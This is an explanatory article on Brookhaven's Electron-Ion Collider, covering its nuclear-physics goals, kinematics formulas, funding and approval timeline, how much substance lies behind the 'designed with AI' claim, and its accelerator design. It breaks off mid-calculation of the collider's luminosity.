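# Brookhaven's Electron-Ion Collider and the AI Designed into It

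## What the collider is for

The Electron-Ion Collider (EIC) is a particle accelerator that Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island in New York, is preparing in partnership with the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility (Jefferson Lab) in Virginia. From the mid-2030s it will collide electrons with ions, which are atoms stripped of their electrons. These ions will range from single protons to heavy nuclei such as gold. Physicists want the $2.8 billion machine so they can study what goes on inside protons and nuclei. In its March 2025 fact sheet, *The Electron-Ion Collider*, Brookhaven promises artificial intelligence in every part of the project, from the accelerator to the detector to the analysis. Most of that AI is meant to deliver more collisions or to measure each one better.

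### Quarks, gluons and the electron as a probe

Every atom has a nucleus of protons and neutrons, which physicists collectively call nucleons. In the 1960s, researchers at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center scattered electrons off protons and found point-like particles inside, now known to be quarks. A proton has two "up" quarks and one "down" quark, a neutron has one up and two down, and gluons hold them together. Gluons carry the strong force much as photons, the particles of light, carry the electromagnetic force. But the strong force between two quarks grows as they move apart, which is why nobody has ever pulled a single quark out of a proton. The theory of the strong force is called quantum chromodynamics, or QCD.

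A proton contains three permanent "valence" quarks, surrounded by a constantly changing mix of gluons and short-lived "sea" quarks. The sea quarks appear because gluons keep splitting into pairs of a quark and an antiquark, which soon vanish again. The older picture of a proton as just three quarks in a bag is about forty years out of date. Physicists call any of these quarks, antiquarks or gluons a parton.

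An electron is a good tool for examining the inside of a proton because, as far as anyone has found, it has no parts of its own. It is also unaffected by the strong force. It acts on quarks through electromagnetism, which theorists can calculate very precisely, so anything hard to explain about how it scatters must come from the proton. Collisions between two protons are harder to interpret because both particles have complicated interiors.

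One serious drawback of the electron is that it cannot strike gluons directly, because they carry no electric charge. Gluons do produce quark-antiquark pairs, and more of these become visible as the resolution of the probe improves. Physicists infer the density of gluons from the rate of that change. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S.-Based Electron-Ion Collider Science* (2018), which made the scientific case for the machine to the US government, warns that this method assumes a weak interaction between quarks and gluons, an assumption that is doubtful where gluons are most crowded. The EIC is to add a second, independent method, which requires running at several beam energies.

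### One collision, with numbers

The basic event at the EIC is deep-inelastic scattering. An electron approaches a proton head-on and emits a virtual photon, which exists only during the exchange. The photon hits one quark, which recoils. The proton breaks up, and the debris turns into a spray of ordinary particles, since quarks cannot travel alone. The electron flies off at an angle with a different energy.

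Two numbers describe each collision. The first, Q², is the square of the momentum the electron transferred to the proton. The smallest distance the photon can resolve is inversely proportional to Q. The second, x, is the fraction of the proton's momentum that the struck quark was carrying. It ranges from almost 1 down to below 0.0001, whereas it would always be near one third if a proton were just three quarks sharing its momentum equally. At low x, the proton's constituents are mostly gluons and sea quarks.

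Both numbers follow from the scattered electron alone. Let E be the electron's energy before the collision, E′ its energy afterwards, α the angle through which it turned, and E_p the proton's energy. Klein and Yoshida (2008), in *Collider Physics at HERA*, give formulas equivalent to these:

Q² = 2EE′(1 − cos α)

y = 1 − (E′/2E)(1 + cos α)

x = Q²/(sy), where s = 4EE_p

The quantity y is the fraction of its energy that the electron loses, measured in the frame where the proton is at rest, and s is the square of the total energy available in the collision.

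*ePIC Early Science Report* (Abbott, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026), the plan for the first years of running by the collaboration building the EIC's detector, includes collisions between 9 GeV electrons and 275 GeV protons. A GeV is the energy an electron gains in crossing a billion volts, and a proton's mass is equivalent to about 0.94 GeV. For these beams, s = 4 × 9 × 275 = 9,900 GeV². If an electron comes out with 6 GeV after turning through 60 degrees, whose cosine is 0.5, then Q² = 2 × 9 × 6 × 0.5 = 54 GeV² and y = 1 − (6/18) × 1.5 = 0.5. This gives x = 54/(9,900 × 0.5), or about 0.011. The photon therefore struck a quark carrying roughly 1 percent of the proton's momentum, and it could resolve details about a thirtieth of the proton's radius.

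Klein and Yoshida show a real event from an earlier collider in which a 27.5 GeV electron bounced almost straight back, through about 150 degrees, and left with about 180 GeV. It gained energy from the collision, as a tennis ball does when it bounces off an oncoming truck. The same formulas give a Q² of about 18,600 GeV² and an x of 0.33, which indicate a hard collision, very probably with a valence quark.

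The accuracy of these formulas is limited by the measurements that go into them. A 2 percent error in E′ produces a 2 percent error in Q², but the error it produces in x is 2 percent divided by y, which is 4 percent in the example above and 40 percent at y = 0.05. When y is small, physicists instead calculate x from the energies and angles of the proton's debris, a method that fails as y approaches 1. Much of the skill in this field is in choosing between such estimates or combining them.

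### Three questions from 2018

The National Academies report identifies three questions that an electron-ion collider could answer and other machines could not: how the nucleon gets its mass, how it gets its spin, and what properties emerge in dense systems of gluons.

A bound object normally weighs slightly less than its parts because binding releases energy. A nucleus, for example, is lighter than its separate nucleons by something under 1 percent. A proton, however, is about 100 times heavier than its three valence quarks, and gluons have no mass. The rest of the proton's mass is energy, which counts as mass through E = mc². The National Academies attribute the largest part of it to the gluon field, though physicists have only inferred that energy and never measured it directly. Published figures for the quarks' share vary. Yano (2025), in *Physics Opportunity at the Electron-Ion Collider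 (EIC)*, puts it at around 9 percent. Adding up the three valence quark masses gives 1 percent, but a full QCD analysis gives quark masses a larger role, as *Science Requirements and Detector Concepts for the Electron-Ion Collider* (2021), the physics community's main planning document, points out. By either figure, at least nine tenths of the proton's mass comes from something other than the masses of its quarks.

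Spin is a particle's built-in angular momentum, and hospitals exploit the proton's every time they take an MRI scan. In the usual units it equals ½. The three-quark picture accounts for that neatly, with two quarks spinning one way and one the other. Then, in the 1980s, an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found that the quarks' spins supply only a small part of the total. The present estimate is about 30 percent. Physicists write the budget as

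½ = ½ΔΣ + ΔG + L

where ΔΣ is the contribution of quark spins, ΔG that of gluon spins, and L that of the partons' orbital motion. With ΔΣ near 0.3, the first term is worth 0.15, and gluon spin and orbital motion have to supply the other 0.35. How they divide it is unclear. Collisions of polarized protons at Brookhaven gave the first evidence that ΔG is not zero, but no experiment has measured the spins of partons with x below about 0.005. Since that is where partons are most numerous, the present values of both ΔΣ and ΔG have wide errors.

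The third question is whether gluons saturate. Physicists find more gluons the lower the x at which they look, but this growth cannot continue forever. At some density the gluons must overlap and begin to merge as fast as they split, a condition called saturation. Theory predicts it, but nobody has established it. Large nuclei make saturation easier to reach. A fast nucleus flattens along its direction of motion, which stacks its nucleons' gluons on top of one another. The number of gluons per unit of area therefore grows as the cube root of the number of nucleons. For gold, with 197 nucleons, that is a factor of nearly 6. The National Academies estimate that reaching the same effect with protons alone would take about 15 times the collision energy. They also say there is no firm prediction of how dense the gluons must be before the simple saturated state appears clearly, so a null result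 would be hard to interpret.

To answer these questions, the committee wanted highly polarized beams, high luminosity and an adjustable energy. In 2018 it judged that neither of the two proposed designs, one from Brookhaven and one from Jefferson Lab, could yet fully meet these requirements.

### What HERA could not do

HERA, at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg, is the only machine that has collided beams of electrons and protons. It took data from 1992 to 2007. Its collisions had a total energy of about 320 GeV, higher than the 20 to 140 GeV of the EIC's full design. Experiments there discovered the steep rise in gluons at low x, and physicists still argue over whether the data contain signs of saturation.

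HERA polarized its electrons but never its proton beam, and it never accelerated any ion heavier than a proton. Researchers proposed in 2003 to put deuterons (nuclei of one proton and one neutron) into the ring, but this was never done. One experiment there, HERMES, did study polarized protons and larger nuclei by firing the electron beam into a stationary target. But a stationary target yields far less collision energy than an oncoming beam, so it cannot reach low x.

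HERA also produced too few collisions to study the rarer processes. A collider's luminosity, multiplied by the cross-section of a process (its probability expressed as an area), gives the number of times per second that the process occurs. HERA's luminosity peaked at 5 × 10³¹ per square centimeter per second, and the EIC is designed to reach 10³³ to 10³⁴. A process with a cross-section of 10⁻³³ square centimeters would have happened about once every 20 seconds at HERA's peak, and would happen between one and ten times a second at the EIC. Over HERA's lifetime, each of its two main experiments collected about 0.5 inverse femtobarns of data, a unit of luminosity added up over time. *Science Requirements and Detector Concepts for the Electron-Ion Collider* puts the need at 10 inverse femtobarns for most of the key topics, and at up to 100 for mapping where quarks and gluons are inside a polarized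 proton.

In a polarized beam, the particles' spins favor one direction. Abbott and colleagues expect both of the EIC's beams to be 70 percent polarized, which means that 85 percent of the particles in each beam spin one way and 15 percent the other. The photon from a polarized electron is more likely to hit quarks that spin in a particular direction. Physicists therefore flip the spins of one beam and compare the collision rates to learn whether quarks at a given x tend to spin with the proton or against it. If the protons' spins point in random directions, the effect averages to zero.

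The less polarized the beams are, the more collisions an experiment needs to reach a given precision. The statistical error on such a comparison is proportional to 1/(P_e P_p √N), where P_e and P_p are the polarizations of the two beams and N is the number of collisions. With both at 70 percent, an experiment needs about four times as many collisions as it would with perfect beams. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which ran at Brookhaven from 2000 to February 2026 and whose tunnel the EIC will reuse, averaged up to 55 percent for protons at 255 GeV, according to *Electron-Hadron Colliders* (2022). If the EIC's protons stayed at that level, the same precision would take 62 percent more collisions than at 70 percent. A few more points of polarization can shorten a run by months, which is one reason accelerator physicists are willing to try new tuning methods.

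### From detector signals to a prediction

Software has to calculate the quantities above from the electrical signals that a detector records. These signals show where charged particles crossed thin sensors and how much energy particles left when they stopped in dense material. They also provide clues, such as flight time, that help to tell one kind of particle from another. A magnetic field bends the paths of charged particles, and the curvature gives their momentum. The software reconstructs the particles from thousands of such signals, then calculates x and Q² from the particles.

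This is a natural task for machine learning, which means fitting a model to data so that it can predict or decide. Most of what is called AI at the EIC is machine learning. *Reconstructing the Kinematics of Deep Inelastic Scattering with Deep Learning* (2021), for instance, uses it to find x. The paper also tabulates the conventional formulas and describes a practice of using the electron's energy and angle when y is above about 0.19, and formulas that include the debris when y is below that.

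To create training data, one program generates, say, a million imaginary collisions and records the true x of each, and a second program simulates the signals the detector would produce. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers; a neural network may have thousands or millions. Fitting the model means changing those numbers a little at a time to reduce the average squared difference between its output and the true x. The fitted model can then predict x from the signals of a new collision.

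A prediction is of little use to a physicist without an error estimate. The usual way to get one is to hold back part of the training data, run the fitted model on it, and measure how far the answers scatter around the true values. If they scatter by 5 percent, the next prediction is given an error of 5 percent. Some models return a separate error estimate for each case, which helps when a decision depends on how far to trust the answer.

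An error obtained in this way, however, holds only for data that resemble the training data. If the simulated detector reads energies correctly but the real one reads them 2 percent too high, every prediction will be off. The held-back examples won't reveal the problem, because they come from the same simulation, and physicists can't check against real EIC collisions until the machine runs. HERA's physicists had a partial remedy in their conventional analyses. They reconstructed the same quantities by several methods with different weaknesses and required the final results to agree, as Klein and Yoshida describe. Physicists can test a neural network in the same way by comparing it with the old formulas in the regions where those formulas work well.

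## What began in 2026, and the claim to be the first collider designed with AI

Collisions at the EIC are about ten years away. In 2026 Brookhaven shut RHIC down, began dismantling it and accepted the first finished parts for the new detector. In May it also published an article calling the EIC the first collider designed with AI. How much that claim can mean depends on which parts of the machine the project can still change.

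### Taking RHIC apart

RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026. On the same day Darío Gil, the US Department of Energy's under secretary for science, visited Brookhaven and announced an approval called CD-3B, which allows the project to spend about $67 million on parts that take a long time to make. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *DOE Approves Next Phase of Funding for Electron-Ion Collider* (2026), these include a power supply for the detector's main magnet, crystals, light-detecting fibers and electronics for sending data. Some of the money will pay for refurbishing second-hand equipment, including hundreds of magnets from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois.

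Crews began removing RHIC's equipment on 13 April. The managers expect to remove or repurpose about 6,500 major components over six years, or roughly 20 a week, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Transformation of RHIC to EIC Begins*. The crews will clear the tunnel one sector at a time so that other teams can install EIC equipment behind them. Headlines in Brookhaven's *Issue Archives* (2026) suggest that by July the crews had taken out the first cryostat, an insulated vessel that keeps superconducting magnets close to absolute zero.

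The project is keeping the whole 2.4-mile tunnel, one of RHIC's two rings of superconducting magnets, the chain of smaller accelerators that feeds it, and a large detector hall. It has to remove the other ring and RHIC's last two detectors. One of them, STAR, recorded the first RHIC collisions in 2000 and stands where ePIC will be. The other, sPHENIX, took data only from 2023 to 2026. Its outermost layer, which measures the energy of particles such as protons and neutrons, will become part of ePIC. The project will also remove 30 steel plates behind sPHENIX, which come from an even older experiment and weigh at least 40 tons each, in case the EIC needs the space later.

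In the talk *Making the EIC possible*, Nagaitsev (2026), the project's technical director, explains that the ring being kept from RHIC must carry three times the beam current it carried there, in shorter and more closely spaced bunches. Engineers will therefore slide sleeves coated with copper and carbon into its beam pipes, take out magnets they no longer need and add new equipment for accelerating and focusing the beam. Reusing the ring saves a great deal of money, but its beam will behave differently from RHIC's, which matters for any software trained on RHIC's records.

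New equipment has started to arrive as well. In the spring, Brookhaven received four electrical substations, the first of 15 ordered under an $11.2 million contract. The full complex will need about 20 more, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *EIC Advances with Arrival of Key Electrical Substations* (2026). In August the project accepted 1,069 lead-tungstate crystals for ePIC, its first completed contract for long-lead parts. The crystals will measure the energy of scattered electrons, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First Procurement Contract Complete for New EIC Detector* (2026). Physicists use this energy, E′, to calculate x and Q².

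### The approvals that are still missing

The Department of Energy approves large projects in steps called Critical Decisions. The Electron-Ion Collider project's milestone list (2025) gives exact dates for the early steps, and later documents give the rest.

| Decision | What it approves | Date for the EIC |
|---|---|---|
| CD-0 | The need for the machine | 19 December 2019 |
| CD-1 | The choice of design and a cost range | 29 June 2021 |
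| CD-3A | A first round of early purchases | 28 March 2024 |
| CD-3B | A second round of early purchases | Announced 6 February 2026 |
| CD-2 | A fixed cost, schedule and scope (the "baseline") | Pending in July 2026 |
| CD-3 | The start of construction | Pending in July 2026 |
| CD-4 | Completion | 2030s |

The sequence looks odd because approvals with a letter after CD-3 are exceptions that let a project buy slow-to-make parts before it has a baseline. This reduces the risk of delay but means buying hardware for a design that could still change. The Department allowed $90 million of such purchases under CD-3A. More than half of that was for the detector, according to *EIC Project Update* (Yeck, 2025), a set of slides by the project director at the time.

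In 2025 Yeck's team divided the EIC into six subprojects that can pass CD-2 and CD-3 separately, so work on the most mature part doesn't have to wait for the rest. The largest is the pair of storage rings, where the electrons and ions will circulate. *EIC Subproject Organizational Update* (Yeck, 2025) sets its target cost at $910 million, including a reserve for unexpected costs. The others are the detector, the region where the beams cross, the electron injectors, the equipment for reaching full energy and luminosity, and project management.

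The subprojects are not equally ready. In January 2026, Nagaitsev (2026) rated the storage rings as a mature design with low risk, and the crossing region as moderately mature with high risk. The detector's design was also mature, but Nagaitsev saw a high risk to its cost because so much of it depends on foreign partners who had not yet signed formal commitments. The list of subprojects no longer had a separate entry for the equipment needed to reach full energy. By July, *EIC Collider Status* (Nagaitsev, 2026) described a machine that reaches about 100 GeV and can be upgraded to 140 GeV, the top of the range the project had long advertised. It is unclear whether the $2.8 billion budget still pays for that upgrade.

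The storage rings were to be reviewed first. In *Director's Review of the Accelerator Storage Rings Subproject to Assess Baseline Readiness*, Yeck (2025) asked outside experts to meet in January 2026 and judge whether the rings could pass both CD-2 and CD-3 reviews between July and September. On 15 July, however, Nagaitsev still described the project as "pre-CD2 and in the design phase". The contents list for the project's November newsletter (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2026) includes the crystals, a visit by Italian officials and a summer intern's magnet stands, but neither approval. A CD-3 for a $910 million subproject would surely have been listed, so the rings had very probably not received it by then.

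Official descriptions can therefore make the EIC sound further along than it is. In June, Stephenson (2026) listed it as "in construction" in slides on the Department's Office of Nuclear Physics. Brookhaven National Laboratory used a similar phrase when it announced the crystals in August, but in November it again called the machine "upcoming" in *The Electron-Ion Collider Is Driving Physics and Training Scientists* (2026). The project has bought parts and cleared space, but general construction still needs CD-2 and CD-3, first for the storage rings and then for the rest of the machine.

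### How the start of construction slipped

Two kinds of work are called construction. One is site work paid for by New York State, in which contractors will clear about six acres in five places around the ring and then put up service buildings. When the first substations arrived in spring 2026, Brookhaven expected this work to begin in June. That summer, Brookhaven wrote in *Allen Weeks Named Electron-Ion Collider Project Director* that it was preparing for a start in early 2027, a delay of at least seven months, but gave no reason for the change.

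The other kind is building the collider itself, and the planned start has moved both earlier and later. A plan shown to EIC-UK (2024), the group of British physicists working on the project, had the baseline approved in early 2026, construction starting in early 2027, and the machine complete at the end of 2033 at the earliest. Then the split into subprojects seemed to allow an earlier start. In May 2025 a panel of outside experts encouraged the project to start construction in 2026. The same month, Yeck (2025) argued in *EIC Planning Update* that starting in late 2026 would build momentum and help the project cope with uncertain funding. Yeck still gave 2026 as the start date in Electron-Ion Collider's *EIC Newsletter* (2025) that autumn and again in December.

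In November 2024, the project planned to get approval for the whole machine in early 2027. If the storage rings get their approval then, it will cover only that subproject.

CD-3B shows how such dates can slip. The project passed its CD-3B review in January 2025 and expected approval that March. The approval was then postponed to August, and by July Yeck was reporting that the Department had paused it until the next year's budget and staffing became clearer. It came eleven months late and covered purchases worth about 2 percent of the project's cost. The storage rings cost more than thirteen times as much as those purchases.

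Brookhaven says the collider will be finished in the mid-2030s, while the milestones listed in May 2025 run to February 2037. The two dates may be compatible, because Yeck's plan has physicists taking their first data while accelerator staff are still commissioning the collider and installing the last equipment. Early science could therefore come well before CD-4.

### Where $2.8 billion is to come from

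In the summer of 2026 Brookhaven put the cost of the EIC at $2.8 billion, of which it had invested about $400 million. The Department of Energy is to pay most of the cost, and New York State is contributing $100 million. The total is at the top of the $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion range that the Department accepted at CD-1 in 2021. It will remain an estimate until CD-2, when it becomes a commitment.

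Congress has been increasing the EIC's annual funding, though from a low base. The US Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $110 million for fiscal year 2025 and $155 million for 2026, and requests $200 million for 2027, which began in October 2026. Brookhaven receives three quarters of the money in each of these years, according to the department's *Funding by Site*. The 2026 amount was more than the $113 million the White House had requested, but less than half of the $325 million that the plan behind the 2021 cost range had assumed for that year, when spending was supposed to peak.

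About $2.4 billion of the cost is left. At $200 million a year, that would take roughly twelve years, until 2038, and New York's $100 million could shorten it by only six months. Spending the same amount by the end of fiscal 2035 would require an average of about $267 million a year. The mid-2030s date therefore depends on Congress providing well above even the increase now under consideration. Further delay also tends to raise the cost, since the project has to pay its staff for longer.

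The 2027 request would take money from the rest of nuclear physics. The program's overall budget would fall by $74.7 million while the EIC's would rise by $45 million, and funding for nuclear theory research would fall by about a third. In 2025, Yeck listed research support among the project's main risks because the EIC depends on university and laboratory physicists whom the construction budget does not pay. Congress may not follow the request. A House committee approved a bill raising the budget of the Department's whole Office of Science by $125 million, to $8.525 billion, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biological research societies.

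Foreign partners were to contribute at least 5 percent of the accelerator and 30 percent of the detector, mainly as equipment. Britain's contribution has lost its funding. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, had approved £58.8 million for the EIC, to run from April 2026 to the end of 2034. British teams were going to work on the accelerator and to build two outer layers of ePIC's silicon tracker, detectors for electrons that scatter at very small angles, and an instrument for measuring luminosity. *Status of UK Funding* (Newman 2026) reports that UKRI withdrew the money in December 2025, when it canceled almost every infrastructure project that had not yet begun.

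The British group then applied for £5 million to £10 million to continue with part of the tracker. ePIC's planners had counted on this smaller grant in preparing the detector's baseline. In July 2026 the group learned that it would not get that either. UKRI was making room for other priorities, including artificial intelligence. The collaboration now has to find someone else to make these parts, pay for them from another budget or simplify the detector.

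### What Brookhaven claims about AI

Brookhaven National Laboratory's May article, *AI Shapes the Design of the Electron-Ion Collider*, describes the EIC as the "world's first collider designed with AI and machine learning", with these technologies "integrated into both its accelerator and detector systems". It ends with a looser version of the claim, "the first collider designed for the AI era". The article does not use the term "AI-native", which is now common in descriptions of new technology.

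Brookhaven is comparing the EIC with RHIC and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometer proton collider at CERN. Physicists have long used AI at both to run the accelerators, identify particles and analyze data, but they often added it years after construction. The comparison is historically fair, since RHIC began running in 2000 and the LHC in 2008, before the rapid progress in neural networks of the 2010s. Operators of SuperKEKB, an electron-positron collider in Japan, have also used machine learning to tune their collider after it was built.

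Being first is less impressive than it sounds, however, because hardly anyone else is building a collider. Nagaitsev calls the EIC the only new one in the coming decades. Any large collider designed in the 2020s would use machine learning somewhere, just as it would use computer-aided drafting. Physicists already use machine learning in design studies for FCC-ee, a proposed electron-positron collider at CERN, and for a possible muon collider. The EIC is ahead of these projects because it has a site, a budget and some of its parts, which has little to do with how its designers use AI.

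The idea also predates 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence for the Electron Ion Collider (AI4EIC)*, Allaire, Ammendola and colleagues urged that AI be part of the facility from the start. At the time, the project expected to begin commissioning its first experiments in 2028.

The phrase "designed with AI" could mean that algorithms helped to choose the design, or that engineers designed the machine so that algorithms could later help to run it. Brookhaven's article mixes examples of both, but it does not name any magnet, sensor or support whose final shape an algorithm chose.

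The better evidence that algorithms helped with the design comes from the detector. Physicists applied an optimization algorithm to one proposed component as early as 2020. A larger project, AI-Assisted Detector Design for the Electron-Ion Collider (AID2E), is building software that tries out many detector layouts and predicts how well each would identify particles. But this software comes too late to shape the basic layout of ePIC. Yeck reported in July 2025 that ePIC's research and development was complete and its technical baseline defined. The software was still in development five months later, when William & Mary (2025), the Virginia university that leads AID2E, announced a $1 million federal grant for the project's next phase. It could still help with details that the engineers have left open, or with a second detector, which the EIC's design has room for but the present project has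 no money for.

On the accelerator side, nearly all the AI is for operation. The EIC-BeamAI collaboration is developing programs that adjust the beam automatically, and Brookhaven reports that in RHIC's pre-accelerators they can maintain beam quality about as well as expert operators. Hoffstaetter (2026), in *The EIC-BeamAI Collaboration*, says the collaboration is funded to work on these machines specifically. The pre-accelerators will serve the EIC, but they were running long before it was designed. Brookhaven's most advanced accelerator AI has thus been added to old equipment, as AI was at the earlier colliders that the laboratory contrasts with the EIC.

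The collaboration does have an argument for starting early. Hoffstaetter de Torquat (2026), in *The EIC-BeamAI Collaboration*, a talk to users of RHIC, calls the EIC probably the most complex accelerator ever built and "too complex to be operated with traditional operator control". The EIC will need to keep two very different beams polarized, cool one of them and make them collide, using tens of thousands of adjustable settings. If operators can't manage that by hand, they will need automatic tuning from the first day, and adding it five years later would waste much of the machine's early running. But no one can yet test whether the EIC is too complex for operators. They ran RHIC, also a complicated machine with polarized beams, for 25 years, and it isn't obvious that the EIC will exceed the limits of conventional automation.

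In June, a month after Brookhaven's article, the project was still looking for partners to develop its main uses of AI in the accelerator. Nagaitsev's talk that month ended with a list of "Opportunities for collaborations" that included AI for a virtual copy of the accelerator, for preserving polarization and for increasing luminosity. Work on these may already have started, since the list also includes the superconducting magnets, which are certainly part of the design.

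### What has to be right before construction

Adding AI to a finished machine often works well. The Department of Energy reports that at CEBAF, Jefferson Lab's existing electron accelerator, AI models have spotted faults in real time and predicted some before they disrupted operation, though CEBAF wasn't designed with this in mind. So the case for considering AI before construction has to rest on what is hard to change afterwards, most of which is hardware.

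The shape of the detector is the clearest example. An algorithm might find that a thinner support or a slightly different angle would let ePIC measure electrons better, but that finding is useful only before someone makes the part. The 1,069 crystals now in storage already have a fixed size. Moving a sensor in a simulation takes some computer time, but moving one inside the finished detector would mean opening up a machine the size of a house and perhaps losing years of operation.

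The readout's capacity is also hard to change. Brookhaven expects ePIC to handle 500,000 collisions a second and produce up to 100 gigabits of data a second, or about 25 kilobytes per collision if both figures apply at once. Engineers have to choose the cables, chips and data links that carry this data, and CD-3B allows the purchase of some of the electronics. If the hardware discards a signal before it reaches a computer, no neural network can recover it later. A design that sends out nearly everything lets physicists decide in the 2030s how to sort it. This is a good reason to plan for machine learning now, though the same design would also suit conventional software.

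In the accelerator, the equivalent choices concern instruments and controls. A tuning program can respond only to beam properties that instruments measure, and it can adjust only the magnets and cavities that a computer can control. Engineers who expect to use such a program can install more monitors, or faster ones, while the tunnel is open. Brookhaven has not published an example of an instrument added to the EIC for this reason. Such an example would be stronger evidence that the collider was designed with AI than another successful tuning test in the old pre-accelerators.

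Physicists don't have to choose the final programs yet. A neural network chosen today to reconstruct collisions would be about ten years old when the first real data arrived, and they will almost certainly have replaced it several times by then. Developing one now is still worthwhile because it shows what the hardware must supply and trains the people who will write its successors. Each construction delay also gives the programmers more time, but it helps the detector's designers much less, since they have already had to order some of the parts.

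The same is true of the large computing systems that the Department of Energy now wants to build for AI. The Genesis Mission is a program to connect the national laboratories' data and computers on a shared AI platform, and the department's 2027 budget request promotes it as a way to analyze large sets of nuclear physics data. Physicists could connect the EIC to such a platform at any time before it runs. The request also describes the EIC's partners as "incorporating AI broadly in its early stages", which supports Brookhaven's account of its intentions but names no particular device.

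RHIC's records are harder to replace because the machine will never run again. Brookhaven plans to train and check its tuning programs on decades of RHIC data, so it needed to save those records in a usable form before crews dismantled the equipment. The records will help most with the ion beam, although the reused ring will carry a much larger current than before. RHIC had no storage ring for electrons, so the programs for that half of the collider will have to start from simulations and other laboratories' experience.

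## How the machine brings electrons and ions into collision

The ion half of the EIC largely exists, because it reuses RHIC's equipment with modifications. Fischer, Pieloni and Lari (2026), in *The Electron-Ion Collider Accelerator Collaboration*, value the reused parts at about $2 billion. The electron half is new from its source to its storage ring, and engineers were still revising its first stages in 2026.

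In both halves of the machine, electric fields inside metal chambers called radio-frequency cavities push the particles forward, while magnets bend and focus the beams. The fields oscillate, so only particles that arrive at the right moment get the right push. Each beam therefore consists of many short packets, called bunches, with gaps between them.

### The ions' route

Protons start in a source that aligns their spins. A linear accelerator takes them to 0.2 GeV, a small ring called the Booster to 1.5 GeV, and a larger one, the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron, to about 24 GeV. In a synchrotron the magnets grow stronger as the particles gain energy, which keeps the particles on the same path. A new transfer line will carry the protons into the Hadron Storage Ring, the surviving RHIC ring after modification. (Protons and nuclei are both hadrons, particles made of quarks.) The protons will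 reach up to 275 GeV there, compared with 255 GeV in RHIC, and circulate for hours.

RHIC's rings held 110 bunches each. The EIC's will start with 290 and, once they are at full energy, split each into four to make 1,160. A passing bunch drags an electric current along the pipe wall, and in RHIC's stainless steel pipes the larger EIC current would produce too much heat for magnets that work at 4.6 degrees above absolute zero. The copper on the new sleeves conducts the current with less heating. The carbon on top of it reduces the number of electrons released when stray electrons hit the wall. With bunches this close together, the released electrons can form a cloud that disturbs the beam. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory and Jefferson Lab's *Electron-Ion Collider Preliminary Design Report 2025* (2026), the cloud does not make the beam unstable in simulations as long as each electron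 that hits the wall releases fewer than 1.2 others on average.

The ions must also stay synchronized with the electrons. Electrons at these energies travel so close to the speed of light that their lap time hardly varies with energy, but protons at 100 GeV are slightly slower than protons at 275 GeV and fall behind by about 15 centimeters a lap. Operators will compensate by shifting the proton orbit up to 12 millimeters inward at low energies or outward at high ones. At 41 GeV, the lowest energy planned, the orbit would have to be 91 centimeters shorter, which is more than the pipe allows. Protons at that energy will instead take a shortcut through an inner arc saved from RHIC's other ring. Brookhaven and Jefferson Lab plan to add the shortcut in a later stage of the project.

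### The electrons' route

The design of the electron injector has changed a great deal. In the version that Ranjbar (2024) described, a linear accelerator would send bunches of 7 nanocoulombs (nC) at 0.4 GeV to a rapid-cycling synchrotron in the RHIC tunnel, and the synchrotron would merge them and raise their energy. But a ring that large needs only very weak magnetic fields to bend electrons of such low energy, and beams in weak fields easily become unstable. In December 2024 Yeck announced that the synchrotron would move to a new 1.4-kilometer ring. Designers also raised the electrons' entry energy to 0.75 GeV. Together, these changes make the magnetic field at entry roughly five times stronger.

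In the current design, a laser knocks electrons out of a semiconductor in a 320-kilovolt gun, in bunches of a little over 1 nC, 30 times a second. The electrons are about 85 percent polarized and leave the gun with their spins along the direction of travel, but the rings need vertical spins. Two devices called Wien filters will each rotate the spins by 45 degrees. In a Wien filter, the forces from crossed electric and magnetic fields cancel, so the electron travels straight while its spin rotates. Wang, Biswas and Wu acknowledge in *Preinjector Design Update for the EIC* that doing this with so much charge at such low energy is beyond the current state of the art. Brookhaven has a research program to develop the filters. The gun is further along and has delivered bunches of more than 11 nC in tests.

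A linear accelerator then raises the electrons' energy to 0.75 GeV. Wang and colleagues simulated this accelerator 80 times with random errors in timing, alignment and power. The final energy varied by only about 1 MeV (0.001 GeV), which is small enough for the next stage.

That stage is the Beam Accumulator Ring, 36 meters around, which will collect 30 small bunches each second and merge them into one of 28 nC, as the synchrotron used to do. In *High-Intensity Beam Accumulator Ring for Electron-Ion Collider*, Dave, DePaola and colleagues started from an old Brookhaven ring that had stored about twice as much charge in a bunch. But measurements on that ring showed that such large bunches grow longer, so the team plans to compress each one just before it leaves. Compression may make the bunch unstable. The team has yet to simulate this fully and may need to add a damper.

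The rapid-cycling synchrotron raises each bunch to its final energy in a fifth of a second or less and sends it to the Electron Storage Ring, which will share the RHIC tunnel with the ion ring. At one bunch per second, filling the storage ring takes about 20 minutes. The injector then keeps replacing old bunches one at a time.

### Beam size and luminosity

How often the particles collide depends mainly on how many there are and how small the beams are where they meet. For two beams of the same size, the luminosity is

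L = f·n·Nₑ·Nₚ / (4π·σx·σy)

where f is the number of laps a bunch makes per second, n the number of bunches in each beam, and Nₑ and Nₚ the numbers of electrons and protons in a bunch. The beam's horizontal and vertical sizes are σx and σy. They are standard deviations, so about two thirds of the particles lie within one σ of the center in each direction.

Beam size comes from two quantities:

σ = √(ε·β*)

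The emittance, ε, is roughly the beam's width multiplied by the spread in its particles' directions. Magnets can reduce one by increasing the other, but they can't reduce the product. The beta function describes how the magnets focus the beam at each point of the ring, and β* is its value at the collision point, where a smaller value means a tighter focus.

Brookhaven National Laboratory and Jefferson Lab's *Electron Ion Collider Parameter Lists* (2025) gives the beam parameters for 10 GeV electrons and 275 GeV protons. The protons have a horizontal emittance of 11.3 nanometers and a horizontal β* of 0.80 meters, so their horizontal size σx is √(11.3 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.80), or 95 micrometers. Their vertical emittance of 1.0 nanometer and vertical β* of 0.072 meters give a vertical size of 8.5 micrometers. The electrons have different emittances (20 and 1.3 nanometers) and β* values (0.45 and 0.056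 meters), but the resulting sizes are the same. Both beams are therefore flat, 11 times as wide as they are high.

A charge of 28 nC is 1.75 × 10¹¹ electrons, and 11 nC is 6.87 × 10¹⁰ protons. Each bunch makes 78,300 laps a second. With the beam sizes in centimeters,

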